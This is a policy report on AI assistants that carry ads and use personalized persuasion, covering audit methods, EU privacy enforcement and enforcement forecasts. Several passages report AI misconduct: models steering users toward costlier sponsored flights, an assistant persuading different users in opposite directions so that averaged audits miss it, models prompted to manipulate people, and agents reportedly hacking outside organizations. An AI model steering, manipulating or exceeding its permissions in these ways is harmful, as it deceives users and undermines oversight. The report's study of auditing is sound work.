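A rule that protects vulnerable people requires still larger tests, because the regulator has to look at subgroups. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 49 subgroups and found a statistically significant advantage for the AI in 45. They could detect it because it was usually several points. If a practice were harmless and a regulator ran 49 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^49, or 92%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 49, which raises the 16 in the formula to about 34. Detecting a 1-point shift then takes 85,000 people per group within each subgroup. If one user in 20 has insomnia, a random sample would need 1.7 million users per group to include 85,000 who have it.

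### What outsiders can test

A large provider could easily run most of these tests. Two groups of 40,000 make up less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI could switch off memory for one group and count each group's purchases through its advertising pixel. Outsiders can't change ChatGPT's memory or instructions, so Velez and colleagues had to build their own assistant and pay people to use it for three months. Their experiment demonstrates what an assistant could do without measuring what any company's assistant is doing.

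| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Different answers or ads for different histories | Effects on real people |
| Paired prompts sent to the model | Whether the model favors a sponsor when told to | The public product's own instructions, memory and ads |
| Donated chats | What an assistant told real users | What it would have told them otherwise |
| Experiments with recruits | Effects on people's choices | Whether a company uses the technique |

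Test accounts come closest to the real product. Velez and colleagues argue that outside audits could catch covert persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. That is right in principle, but an auditor might have to read many conversations. If an assistant raises a subject in 3.4% of ordinary conversations, an auditor needs to read 87 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Personalization can also hide persuasion that pushes different users in opposite directions. Their assistant argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, so an auditor who averaged across accounts might have found little bias.

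Companies can make auditing their chatbots slow or risky. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes an audit limited to 150 questions every three hours and warns that a company's terms may forbid automated testing. The audit tested the public chatbot because a model can perform differently there than through the interface for developers (the API). *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) suggests that auditors without access might test a copy, but the results are unreliable unless they know which model and instructions the company uses.

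Paired prompts are a relatively inexpensive way to test models. In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 23 models to prioritize sponsoring airlines, without making this a firm order. When an otherwise similar flight was available at almost half the price, 18 of the models still recommended the sponsored one more than half the time. The test shows how readily the models comply with such an instruction, but not whether any company has given it.

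The results also depend on how the user words the request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested ways for users to avoid this steering. The best short addition to the user's request reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. An auditor whose requests happened to include that addition would find almost no steering.

Donated chats show how people actually use assistants. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their GDPR right of access to obtain their ChatGPT histories and gave them to researchers. The files included the time of each message and the model that answered. But people choose whether to donate, and someone who has discussed a divorce or a debt may well not. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) notes this bias in its collection of 553 donated chats with AI companions. That collection also lacked the settings that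 users and companies had chosen. If the sleepless user donated her chats, researchers could see that the assistant recommended a mattress, but not whether it would have recommended the same one to someone who slept well.

### Rules that avoid proving an effect

Lawmakers could instead regulate something that leaves a record. The simplest option is to ban certain inputs, such as health conversations, from the systems that choose ads and rank paid products. Inspectors would then not have to measure anyone's choices.

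A ban on using stored personal data is a good privacy rule but a weak rule against persuasion, because an assistant can persuade without that data. Wu and colleagues included details in their requests that hinted at the user's occupation and wealth. Without any stored profile, the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight an average of 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% to those who seemed poor. The small average effect of personal data also suggests that a ban would do little to limit persuasion.

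A law could address persuasion more directly by forbidding operators to instruct or train a general assistant to sell particular products. Investigators would look for evidence in the assistant's instructions, its training rewards and the operator's contracts with advertisers. The e-book experiment supports this approach, since the instruction to persuade accounted for most of the difference. Salvi and colleagues themselves suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims.

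An operator could respond by training for something that only correlates with sales, such as return visits or user satisfaction. Satisfaction ratings might not reveal steering, since people in the e-book experiment liked every version of the chatbot better than ordinary search, including those that steered them. The law would also need an exception for a shop's own assistant, which customers expect to sell things.

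Lawmakers could also require providers to keep records and test their assistants for manipulation. This would address the lack of access, but someone would have to decide what counts as a good test. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. When the researchers told a model to use manipulative techniques in policy discussions, 30.3% of its replies contained one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions often changed people's beliefs and behavior about equally. A company could therefore remove manipulative phrases without making its assistant less persuasive.

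The results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where one task involved choosing a sleep supplement. A provider that tested only health advice in Britain could report a low risk and still have a serious problem with financial advice in India. Storing more conversations for inspectors also creates more sensitive data that could be leaked or misused. Providers could reduce that risk by recording the assistant's instructions and the commercial offers available to it, and keeping full chats only for a small sample.

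The remaining option is to shift the burden of proof to the company, as the GDPR does for consent. Once a regulator showed that a company earned money from a recommendation, the company, which has the data, would have to prove that it had not manipulated the user. But proving that an effect is absent is as hard as proving that it exists. Ruling out a 1-point shift would again take roughly 40,000 people per group, which is easy for ChatGPT but impossible for a new competitor with 30,000 users. The rule could therefore punish small companies for lacking evidence and strengthen the largest ones.

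A narrower rule would require the company to prove only that payment did not change its assistant's answers. Velez and colleagues replayed participants' earlier conversations with new instructions to estimate how often their assistant would bring up basic income. A company could similarly replay a sample of mattress questions with and without the information about who was paying, and give an inspector both sets of answers. It would need to run each question many times because answers vary. Even a small company could afford this, since it requires no human participants. The comparison would miss any bias the model had already learned in training, so the inspector would also need the training records.

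## How AI assistant companies have handled advertising and privacy rules so far

For now, users mostly have to rely on a company's promise that advertisers don't affect its assistant's answers. OpenAI makes this promise for ChatGPT, but Zoltan (2026) points out in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* that nobody outside the company can verify it. Outsiders can more easily establish which assistants carry ads and what data the companies say they use to choose the ads.

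### Which assistants carry ads

Zoltan checked the companies' help and privacy pages on 6 December 2026.

| Product | Where ads appear | Data that can select them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers on the Free and Go plans, in 89 countries | Current chat and rough location; with personalization, also past chats, memory and reactions to ads |
| Microsoft Copilot | In chats of signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | Current chat; with personalization, also chat history, memories and other Microsoft data |
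| Google's AI answers in Search | Inside the answer, only in English and in 12 countries | The search; with personalization, also Google's ad profile |
| Meta AI | Not in the chat, but on Facebook and Instagram | Typed and spoken chats, except on topics Meta lists as sensitive |
| Amazon's Alexa | In shopping chats and, on Alexa+, in conversation | Amazon activity |

Meta AI is the only one of the five without a setting that keeps chats or other personal data out of ad selection.

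Four other assistants had no ads, but only Anthropic had publicly committed to keeping its assistant ad-free. It made that pledge for Claude in February 2026 and could withdraw it. Perplexity phased out its ads in late 2025. Google's Gemini app had none, but a job listing reported on 1 December was for someone to add them. Advertisers heard in August 2025 that they would be able to buy placement in Grok, but Zoltan found no evidence that this had launched.

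OpenAI promises to always offer a way to avoid ads, including a free one. People on the Free plan can switch ads off, but they then get fewer messages and may lose features such as image generation. The Go plan, which costs $8 a month in the United States, also shows ads but doesn't offer this option.

### What the regional differences show

OpenAI turns personalized ads on by default where it offers them, but they are "not initially available" in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Meta doesn't use AI chats for ads in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Google doesn't show ads in its AI answers in the EU.

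Privacy law is the obvious explanation, and Meta's list of excluded places offers some support for it. The EU, Britain and South Korea are all on the list, and all have strict privacy laws. The Digital Markets Act could explain the EU's exclusion, but it doesn't apply in the other two. Brazil isn't on the list, though its privacy law closely resembles the GDPR, so the text of the law can't be the whole explanation. Companies may also consider how likely a regulator is to act.

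Some of the gaps may have little to do with privacy. Google's ads appear only in English, which would exclude most of the EU, though not Ireland. ChatGPT's ads reached Europe on 24 August 2026, 28 weeks after the first American test, but Japan and Brazil also waited months. OpenAI launched the same product in Europe but held back one feature, personalization, which is better evidence that privacy rules made a difference.

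OpenAI's word "initially" suggests that personalized ads will come to Europe later, and its privacy policy already provides for them. If they do, European law will have changed the default without preventing the practice. The change in default could still matter a great deal, since most people refused when Apple made apps ask for permission to track them.

### OpenAI's legal bases in Europe

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on the day the ads arrived, gives people on the Free and Go plans different kinds of advertising depending on their choices. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, counts three modes:

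- **Personalized ads** can draw on past chats, reactions to earlier ads and information from advertisers, such as purchases. The legal basis is consent.
- **Generic ads** draw on the current chat, location, time of day and device type. The legal basis is legitimate interests.
- **No ads** is the free option with additional limits.

Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* notes that OpenAI is starting with consent, which Meta adopted after trying two other legal bases. OpenAI's plan also resembles the free, less personalized alternative that the EDPB recommended to large platforms in 2024. The Meta cases seem to have influenced OpenAI even though it was not a party to them, a benefit that a count of unpaid fines would miss.

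Clara Westbrook, a privacy lawyer quoted by Digiday, worries that people who want no ads will feel pressure to pay. The free option without ads partly addresses this concern, but its lower usage limits also create some pressure. Regulators can't yet judge the consent screen for personalized ads because OpenAI has not introduced those ads in the EEA.

The generic ads raise a harder question because the "context" in ChatGPT is what one person has written about herself. Suppose the sleepless user says she has lain awake since her marriage ended and asks which mattress would suit someone who now sleeps alone. An ad based on that chat is contextual, but it may use more intimate information than most behavioral ads do.

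A user can return to the same ChatGPT conversation for months, and OpenAI's policy sets no limit on how old the messages its advertising system uses from that conversation can be. Meta's less personalized ads, by contrast, use data from no more than the previous two hours.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for relying on legitimate interests. The user has just raised the subject, the ads help pay for a free service, and she can switch them off. The CJEU's 2023 judgment against Meta concerned profiles built from people's activity across many services and websites, not ads matched to one conversation. But OpenAI must show that no less intrusive method would work as well. A regulator could ask why the system needs the whole chat to choose an ad when the word "mattress" might be enough.

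Health information is a bigger problem, because legitimate interests are not an exception to the GDPR's ban on using it. If OpenAI's filter misses a health conversation in Europe, the resulting ad could violate the GDPR as well as OpenAI's own policy.

People also have an absolute right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing. If generic ads count as direct marketing, OpenAI must stop using the chats of anyone who objects. A regulator would then have to decide whether OpenAI may reduce that person's message limit in return.

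Contextual ads have a weakness, because an assistant's reply can bring old information into the current chat. OpenAI may have dealt with this. Its help page lists "personalized model responses" only among the signals the company uses when personalization is on. If a user has refused personalized ads, the advertising system should therefore ignore a reply that mentions her night shifts from an earlier chat. The European policy doesn't repeat this limit.

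### Tracking outside the chat

OpenAI can also learn what people do on advertisers' websites. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) describes how this works, based on an investigation by the security site Buchodi's Threat Intel:

1. When someone uses ChatGPT, the browser creates a random identifier, and OpenAI's server returns a signed token that ties it to the person's account.
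2. The browser passes the token to OpenAI's advertising server, which stores the identifier in a cookie that lasts a year.
3. When the person visits a site that contains OpenAI's measurement pixel, the browser sends the cookie back, and the pixel can report the page or purchase.

The browser sends the cookie when it requests the pixel's code, before any privacy setting in that code can take effect. The researcher did not see OpenAI match a visit to an account, which would happen on OpenAI's servers, but the token links the two, so OpenAI has the information to do so. The token also recorded a consent decision, "analytics allowed", so the system evidently takes some account of consent, though agreeing to analytics is not obviously the same as agreeing to advertising.

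The pixel also collected personal details that advertisers had not deliberately sent, from forms, page text and other tracking tools. These details accounted for 685 recorded events, compared with 255 for details that advertisers sent deliberately. Current versions collect email addresses and phone numbers. An earlier version also collected names and locations, until a restriction on 27 August 2026.

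In a test of American telehealth sites, Zoltan found that the pixel sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction. OpenAI can therefore receive health information from advertisers' sites even though it keeps ads out of health conversations. The Flo verdict against Meta shows that a company can be liable for receiving such data through its tracking code.

OpenAI's *Ad Tools DPA*, a data protection contract, makes advertisers responsible for obtaining any consent the law requires. This is a weak safeguard in Europe, where many sites appear to collect data even after visitors refuse cookies. Under the contract, OpenAI and the advertiser are also not joint controllers, who would share legal responsibility for the data. A court may disagree, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that a shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its site was jointly responsible with Facebook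 for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook.

OpenAI also began sharing users' cookie IDs and email addresses with advertising partners to promote its own products on services such as Instagram, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*. WIRED found the setting that allows this sharing already on in two free accounts but not in paying ones. OpenAI says it doesn't share chats.

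### Excluded ages and topics

OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It relies on the age people give and on a model that estimates age from signals such as when they use ChatGPT and what they discuss. To protect minors from advertising, OpenAI therefore has to analyze adults' behavior too.

Ads are also not supposed to appear near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. No systematic public test appears to have measured how often either exclusion fails. If one in ten of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users discussed their health in a given week, a filter that worked for 99% of them would still fail for 1.2 million people, though some of those people see no ads anyway.

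The excluded topics may also change. AdExchanger's *I asked ChatGPT where my ads were but it was wrong* suggests that OpenAI may eventually "expand responsibly" into personal conversations that currently attract few ads. No law specifically requires the current exclusions, though the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data would make some of them hard to drop in Europe.

### Investigations of ads in assistants

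New York's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena on 12 June 2026, four months after ads first appeared in ChatGPT, as part of an investigation that reportedly involves dozens of states. According to HNGN's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General Over ChatGPT Ads* (2026), the subpoena covers advertising, health data, user engagement, and protections for minors and older people. OpenAI says it is cooperating. The investigation was six months old in December, while the earlier FTC and Texas settlements with Facebook and Google took 16 to 39 months.

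Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) noted that it was unclear how regulators would treat ads in chatbots. By early December, 15 weeks after ChatGPT's ads started there, no formal European complaint or inquiry specifically about chatbot ads appears to have become public. A GDPR complaint about ChatGPT's ads would go to Ireland's regulator, because OpenAI's Irish company is responsible for the data of users in the EEA.

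### Italy's fines on OpenAI and Replika

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, has taken the most formal action against AI assistants so far. Its cases predate ads in ChatGPT, but they show that a regulator can act quickly and that its decision can easily fail.

| Step | ChatGPT | Replika |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency ban | 30 March 2023 | 2 February 2023 |
| Decision to fine | 2 November 2024 | 10 April 2025 |
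| Months from ban to fine | 19 | 26 |
| Amount | €15 million | €5 million |
| Appeal | Fine annulled on 18 March 2026 | No outcome known |

Both decisions took less than half as long as Ireland's 55-month Facebook case, and the bans came much sooner. Italy blocked ChatGPT ten days after a data breach, and the service returned on 28 April 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. By then OpenAI had added a privacy notice, age checks, and a way for users to opt out of having their chats used for training.

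The Garante later found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, among other violations. The court annulled the whole decision, without ruling on these findings, because Ireland had recognized OpenAI's Dublin office as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before the fine.

The dispute was over whether Italy could keep a case about conduct that had ended before that date. The Garante had sent evidence of continuing violations to Ireland and kept the case on completed ones. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a regulator has already made a final decision. The opinion describes itself as "mainly" concerning continuing violations, but the court reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only". According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why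 did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the court also reasoned that a regulator's jurisdiction should not depend on first deciding what kind of violation occurred.

Italy could have avoided the problem by reaching a decision within ten and a half months of the ban. France had taken less time than that to fine Google in 2019. But Italy did not open formal proceedings until 26 January 2024, 20 days before Ireland recognized the office.

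PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* treats the ruling as evidence of a structural weakness. A company can launch across Europe, open an office in one country and have pending cases moved there. But OpenAI set up its Irish company on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban, so there is less support for the idea that it did this to escape the Italian case. Until it had a recognized office, it also faced possible action from every national regulator.

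The appeal was fairly quick, with a ruling 16 months after the decision. The court suspended the fine during the appeal on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. Companies that appeal in Ireland don't have to provide a guarantee.

The Replika fine went to Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *AI*, a press release of May 2025, notes that the decision was under appeal. The ban quickly led Luka to add age checks, but they still didn't work properly two years later. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million* reports that users could still change their date of birth after registering without any verification.

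### Changes without a fine

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found that by March 2026, 39 months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's regulator was the only one in Europe to have issued a final decision about the launch. A court later annulled that decision, and the questions about training data, age checks and transparency are now presumably for Ireland's regulator to decide.

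The same article says informal pressure has achieved much more. In June 2024 Ireland persuaded Meta to pause plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and a better way to object. In August 2024 Ireland took X to court over the use of posts to train Grok, and within weeks X agreed to stop. The article goes too far in saying that OpenAI would not have established a European presence voluntarily, because OpenAI created its Irish company before the Italian ban.

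These interventions were fast because the regulator could threaten to stop the product or its training immediately. They also left the law unsettled. Ireland, for example, opened its formal Grok inquiry eight months after X's promise. Regulators may find it harder to get similar promises about advertising, because a privacy notice or an age check costs a company little, while a company that stops using chats to choose ads may lose revenue every day.

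## Forecasts for rules on personalized persuasion, with the arithmetic

No European complaint about ads in an AI assistant has become public, so forecasts about such cases have to start from older cases. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed forecasting from similar past cases, because people who plan a project tend to study its details and ignore how similar projects turned out. Kahneman's example was a team he belonged to, which expected to finish a school textbook in about two years. One member then recalled that comparable teams had needed seven to ten years, and that many had never finished. The textbook took eight years. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, later turned the idea into a formal procedure called reference class forecasting.

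The classes available here are tiny. If something happened in three cases out of three, a forecaster shouldn't conclude that it always will. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

Estimate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Three out of three then gives 4/5, or 80%.

The method's known weakness is that its answer can depend on which class of past cases is chosen, which philosophers call the reference class problem. The GDPR, the Digital Markets Act and the DSA each led to a first fine on a large company within 28 months of applying to such companies. By Laplace's rule, that suggests an 80% chance of a fine under the AI Act by December 2028, 28 months after the AI Office began enforcing it. But this class counts fines for any violation. Article 5's two rules on manipulation fit the question better, but they have applied for 22 months without a known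 case to learn from. Starting from that record gives only about an 11% chance of a fine on an AI assistant by the end of 2030.

### Five forecasts

The probabilities and adjustments below are this report's own estimates, made in December 2026. The adjustments are judgments, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| What is forecast | When to check | Own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A fine under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) on the provider of a general-purpose assistant, with no appeal left | 31 December 2031 | 2% |
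| Time from a GDPR complaint about an assistant's ads to the lead authority's first decision | When it decides a complaint filed between 2 April and 31 December 2027 | Median 39 months, 80% range 20 to 77 |
| An EU or national authority has collected at least half of a fine above €100 million over an assistant's ads or persuasion | Five years after the fine, if imposed by the end of 2029 | 26% |
| ChatGPT shows ads personalized from past chats in at least one EEA country | 31 December 2027 | 70% |
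| Share of minors' test accounts that get no ads based on past chats | Within two years after a ban clearly covers assistants | 81%, range 64% to 94% |

Before an authority can issue a final fine for manipulation, it has to open a case. As a rule of thumb, something that hasn't happened in *T* months has a *t*/(*T* + *t*) chance of happening in the next *t* months. With 22 months gone and 25 left until the end of 2028, the chance of a first manipulation case by then is 25/47, or 53%. That case could easily concern a companion chatbot or a game instead of a general-purpose assistant, so the estimate for an assistant is half that, about 27%.

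The case would then have to end in a fine by the end of 2030. One of the Commission's four DSA results up to the end of 2025 was a fine. It has since fined the online shops Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million), bringing the total to three fines in six results, or 50%. Proving significant harm is harder than proving a poor risk assessment, so the estimate is 40%.

Any appeals would also have to finish by the end of 2031. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reports that appeals against the Commission's €4.34 billion competition fine over Android, imposed in 2018, ended only in July 2026, about eight years later. The chance of finishing in time is perhaps 20%, and most of that comes from the possibility that a company might not appeal.

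The result is 0.27 × 0.40 × 0.20, or about 2%. Raising each of the three factors by half would bring it to only 7%. The chance that an authority imposes a fine at all, leaving out appeals, is 0.27 × 0.40, or about 11%.

Informal pressure or a corrective order is more likely than a fine. The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" when it checks general-purpose models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor (2026). National authorities can order a company to correct or withdraw a system, generally within 15 working days (JURIST, *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes*, 2026).

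The forecast median time from a complaint to a decision is roughly 39 months, which is also how long a disputed case should take under the new procedure with a full extension. Of the five large complaints from 2018, only the one against Amazon led to a decision within that time, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of (1 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 29%. The new deadlines add 20 percentage points because regulators will probably meet some of them. Clearer law and Ireland's two extra commissioners add 10, while Ireland's growing backlog and the unsettled status of ads based on the current chat subtract 10. The total is 49%.

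If no other regulator objects and Ireland meets every deadline, a case could take 20 months: 3 for the transfer, 15 for the draft, 1 for the other regulators to respond and 1 for the final decision. The chances of a case taking less than 20 months or more than the 77 months LinkedIn's took are about 10% each.

If the sleepless user complains on 1 July 2027, the median date for a decision is therefore 1 October 2030, 39 months later. If she complains before 2 April 2027, the new deadlines won't apply. Without the 20 percentage points they add, the chance of a decision within 39 months is 29%, and 55 months is a better median. An amicable resolution would not count as a decision in either case.

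Whether a large fine is collected depends mostly on who imposes it. A bank guarantee or provisional payment doesn't count as collection, because the company can get it back.

| Who imposes the fine | Chance of this route | Chance of collecting half within five years | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| European Commission | 35% | 30% | 10.5% |
| Another national authority | 15% | 70% | 10.5% |
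| Total | 100% | | 26% |

Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021 and had not collected it five years later. Google's Android fine was also still under appeal after five years, though courts eventually upheld 95% of it. The Commission's estimate is higher than Ireland's because some companies will accept a fine or lose their appeals faster. France's highest administrative court, for example, upheld Google's €50 million privacy fine in 17 months. AliExpress, however, plans to appeal its fine, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026).

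A company usually ends up paying most of its fine or none of it, so the single most likely share of the fine paid after five years is zero.

**Personalized ads in Europe.** Technology companies often launch a product in the United States and bring it to the EU later. The delay was about 4 months for Google's Bard chatbot, 5 for Meta's Threads, just over 6 for ads in ChatGPT, 10 for Google's AI Overviews and 18 for Meta AI. By the end of 2027, personalized ads in ChatGPT will have been available in the United States for almost 23 months. All five products reached the EU in less time than that, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%, that personalized ads in ChatGPT will too.

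That class overstates the chance of a launch because people forget products that never arrived, so the estimate drops by 10 points. It drops by another 10 because chat histories contain health information, and rises by 5 because OpenAI's European privacy policy already describes these ads. The result is 71%, or about 70%. A test limited to OpenAI's staff would not count as a launch.

**Protecting minors.** In the TikTok test by Solarova and colleagues, minors' accounts received 95% fewer paid ads than adult accounts. An assistant that shows no ads at all to known minors should do slightly better, perhaps 97%. Minors who claim to be adults are the larger problem. Suppose that one minor in three gives a false age and the company detects half of them:

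Compliance = 2/3 × 97% + 1/3 × 50% = 81%

If half of minors gave a false age and the company caught 30% of them, the result would be 64%. If a fifth gave a false age and the company caught 80% of them, the result would be 94%. An auditor could run the paired-account test with accounts that behave like a 15-year-old's and give the chosen share of them adult birthdates.

This is much better than the record of cookie banners, mainly because a few companies run most assistants. However, the test would count only ads, so an assistant could recommend products to a 15-year-old in its answers and still score 100%.

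If the Digital Fairness Act clarifies what the ban covers and applies from March 2030, the deadline for the test will be March 2032. Researchers could learn something sooner. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that ChatGPT's designation under the DSA lets approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study large-scale risks, including those to minors.

### What could change the pace

Central supervision should speed up cases because the AI Office doesn't have to negotiate with a lead authority, but the office also needs enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

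Regulators could also use AI. In Ireland, the longest delays came between the end of an investigation and a finished draft, and AI could help with much of the work at that stage, such as sorting submissions and drafting routine passages. But complainants already use AI to send the Irish regulator more paperwork, and companies' lawyers can do the same. The forecasts therefore make no adjustment for regulators' use of AI.

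Political pressure could slow regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that President Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. If such pressure halved the chance that a manipulation case ends in a fine, the 11% estimate would fall to about 5%.

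Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains. Authorities may well bring these cases first, because they can prove a violation without showing that anyone's decision changed. Children's safety is another competing priority. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), published by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, finds it throughout the Commission's recent DSA cases. That makes action over a minor's chats more likely than action over an adult's mattress purchase.

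Assistants also change much faster than regulators decide cases. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Even at a slower pace of one release every three months, a 39-month GDPR case would span 13 releases and a 24-month DSA case would span eight. An investigator might spend a year measuring how one model sells products, and the company could then reply that nobody uses that model anymore. Similarly, Meta had replaced its consent screen before the Commission ruled on it.

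A rule limiting which chats the advertising system may read would stay relevant longer, because a company can replace the model without changing that system. The pace of model releases is one reason the forecast for a manipulation fine is so low, but it has little effect on the forecast for a GDPR decision.

### Other laws as reference classes

Cases under newer laws moved faster than the Irish privacy cases. The figures below run from the formal opening to the decision.

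| Law | Case | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer law | Italy and Facebook, 2018 | 8 |
| Digital Markets Act | Apple, 2025 | 13 |
| Digital Markets Act | Meta, 2025 | 13 |
| DSA | Temu, 2026 | 20 at most |
| DSA | X, 2025 | 24 |
| DSA | AliExpress, 2026 | 28 |
| Digital Markets Act | Google, 2026 | 28 |

The median is at most 20 months. Comparing it with the GDPR forecast requires adding the time between a complaint and the opening of a case. That took 3 months for Facebook in Ireland, while the complaint about X's ad targeting had gone at least 16 months without a decision. Adding 3 to 16 months gives roughly 23 to 36 months, still less than the forecast of 39 months.

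The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the table contains only finished cases. The European Commission opened its DSA case against Meta in April 2024 and did not reach preliminary findings on scam ads until December 2026, 31 months later.

A decision may also take months to change anything. After the AliExpress fine of 20 July, the company had three months to submit a plan, a board of national regulators then had a month to comment, and the Commission had another month to decide (Cyprus Mail, 2026). That adds five months before the company has to start carrying out the final plan. Further steps may follow. When the Commission accepted Temu's plan in October 2026, it gave the company four months to produce an interim assessment (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). Google, by contrast, had 60 days to end the practices for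 which the Commission fined it in July 2026.

Consumer law has the widest range. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, fined Facebook €10 million in November 2018 after an eight-month investigation. Half of the fine was for misleading people by calling the service free, and the courts upheld it. The other half was for the aggressive practice of pressuring users over data sharing, and the courts annulled it. Manipulation cases may therefore be hard to prove, since pressure was harder to establish than a misleading statement. Germany's dispute over the same word, "free", concerns a statement from 2015 and is still before the EU's highest court.

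The first decision on an assistant's ads may therefore come from a consumer authority, perhaps over a hidden commission, while a GDPR complaint is still pending in Ireland. The 39-month estimate covers only the privacy route, so it is a poor estimate of how long the sleepless user would wait for any authority to act.

### The case against using privacy history

A reasonable objection is that the delays in the 2018 cases may be a poor guide to future ones, because the system that produced them no longer exists. Regulators spent years working out whether a contract could justify behavioral advertising, and the courts have now settled that question. Lawmakers responded to the delays with deadlines and central enforcement. Companies learned too, which is why OpenAI started with consent.

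The AI Office's first weeks support this objection. Its powers began on 2 August 2026, and by 9 October it had sent formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as targets of an investigation after their agents hacked outside organizations. The companies had already volunteered documents, which the office considered insufficient. The office might act just as quickly on an equally visible scandal about manipulation.

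But a quick start does little to predict when a case will end. The AI Office sent its requests in less than ten weeks, and Ireland opened its Facebook inquiry in only 12 weeks but took more than four years to finish it. Some lawyers already dispute the new requests, arguing that the AI Act's research exemption covers models that a company is still testing. Large companies will keep using their rights to respond, challenge evidence and appeal under any law. The AliExpress case took 28 months even with a new law and a central regulator.

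The objection justifies faster forecasts than the old record alone would give, so the estimated lag is 39 months instead of 55 or 77. The objection is weaker for manipulation, where courts have settled very little. The first cases about AI assistants may move as slowly as the early GDPR cases, even if later ones do not. Authorities may also treat the first offenders leniently, as the Commission did when it counted the DSA's newness in AliExpress's favor.

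### Published forecasts

Existing forecasts cover AI enforcement in general or large privacy fines, and none of those below concerns manipulation. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, traders in May put the chance that an EU authority would publicly announce formal action under the AI Act against a leading AI company in 2026 at 63% (Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action*). Only 11 people had traded. A formal request for information counted as formal action, so the October requests probably met the condition, though the Commission did not name the companies.

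That 63% is compatible with a 2% chance of a final manipulation fine. A request for information comes at the start of a case, and the October requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring. A final fine for manipulation would require a different investigation, proof of harm and years of appeals.

A question on the forecasting site Metaculus had more participants but set an even lower threshold. In November 2025, 85 forecasters gave a 35% chance that the European Commission would designate at least one general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk by the end of that year (Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025)). Designation gives a company extra duties but does not mean that it broke any rule.

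Another Manifold market, *Will a G7 data authority fine a major AI agent provider*, covered whether a privacy regulator in a G7 country would fine a major provider of AI agents more than $100 million over privacy violations by those agents before the end of 2026. It showed 26%, but only one person had traded, so the figure was that person's guess. Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI would have been far too small to count even if the court had not annulled it. With less than four weeks left and no such fine known to be close, the probability seems to be at most 1%.

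Five Metaculus forecasters expected the largest GDPR fine before 2031 to be about €2.62 billion, with a range of €1.65 billion to €5.19 billion. The estimate appears beside skmmcj's *Will the EU impose a Digital Markets Act fine during Q4 2025?* (2025). Even the top of that range is slightly below the €5.3 billion fine that would match the operator's gain in the earlier example of using old chats for advertising.
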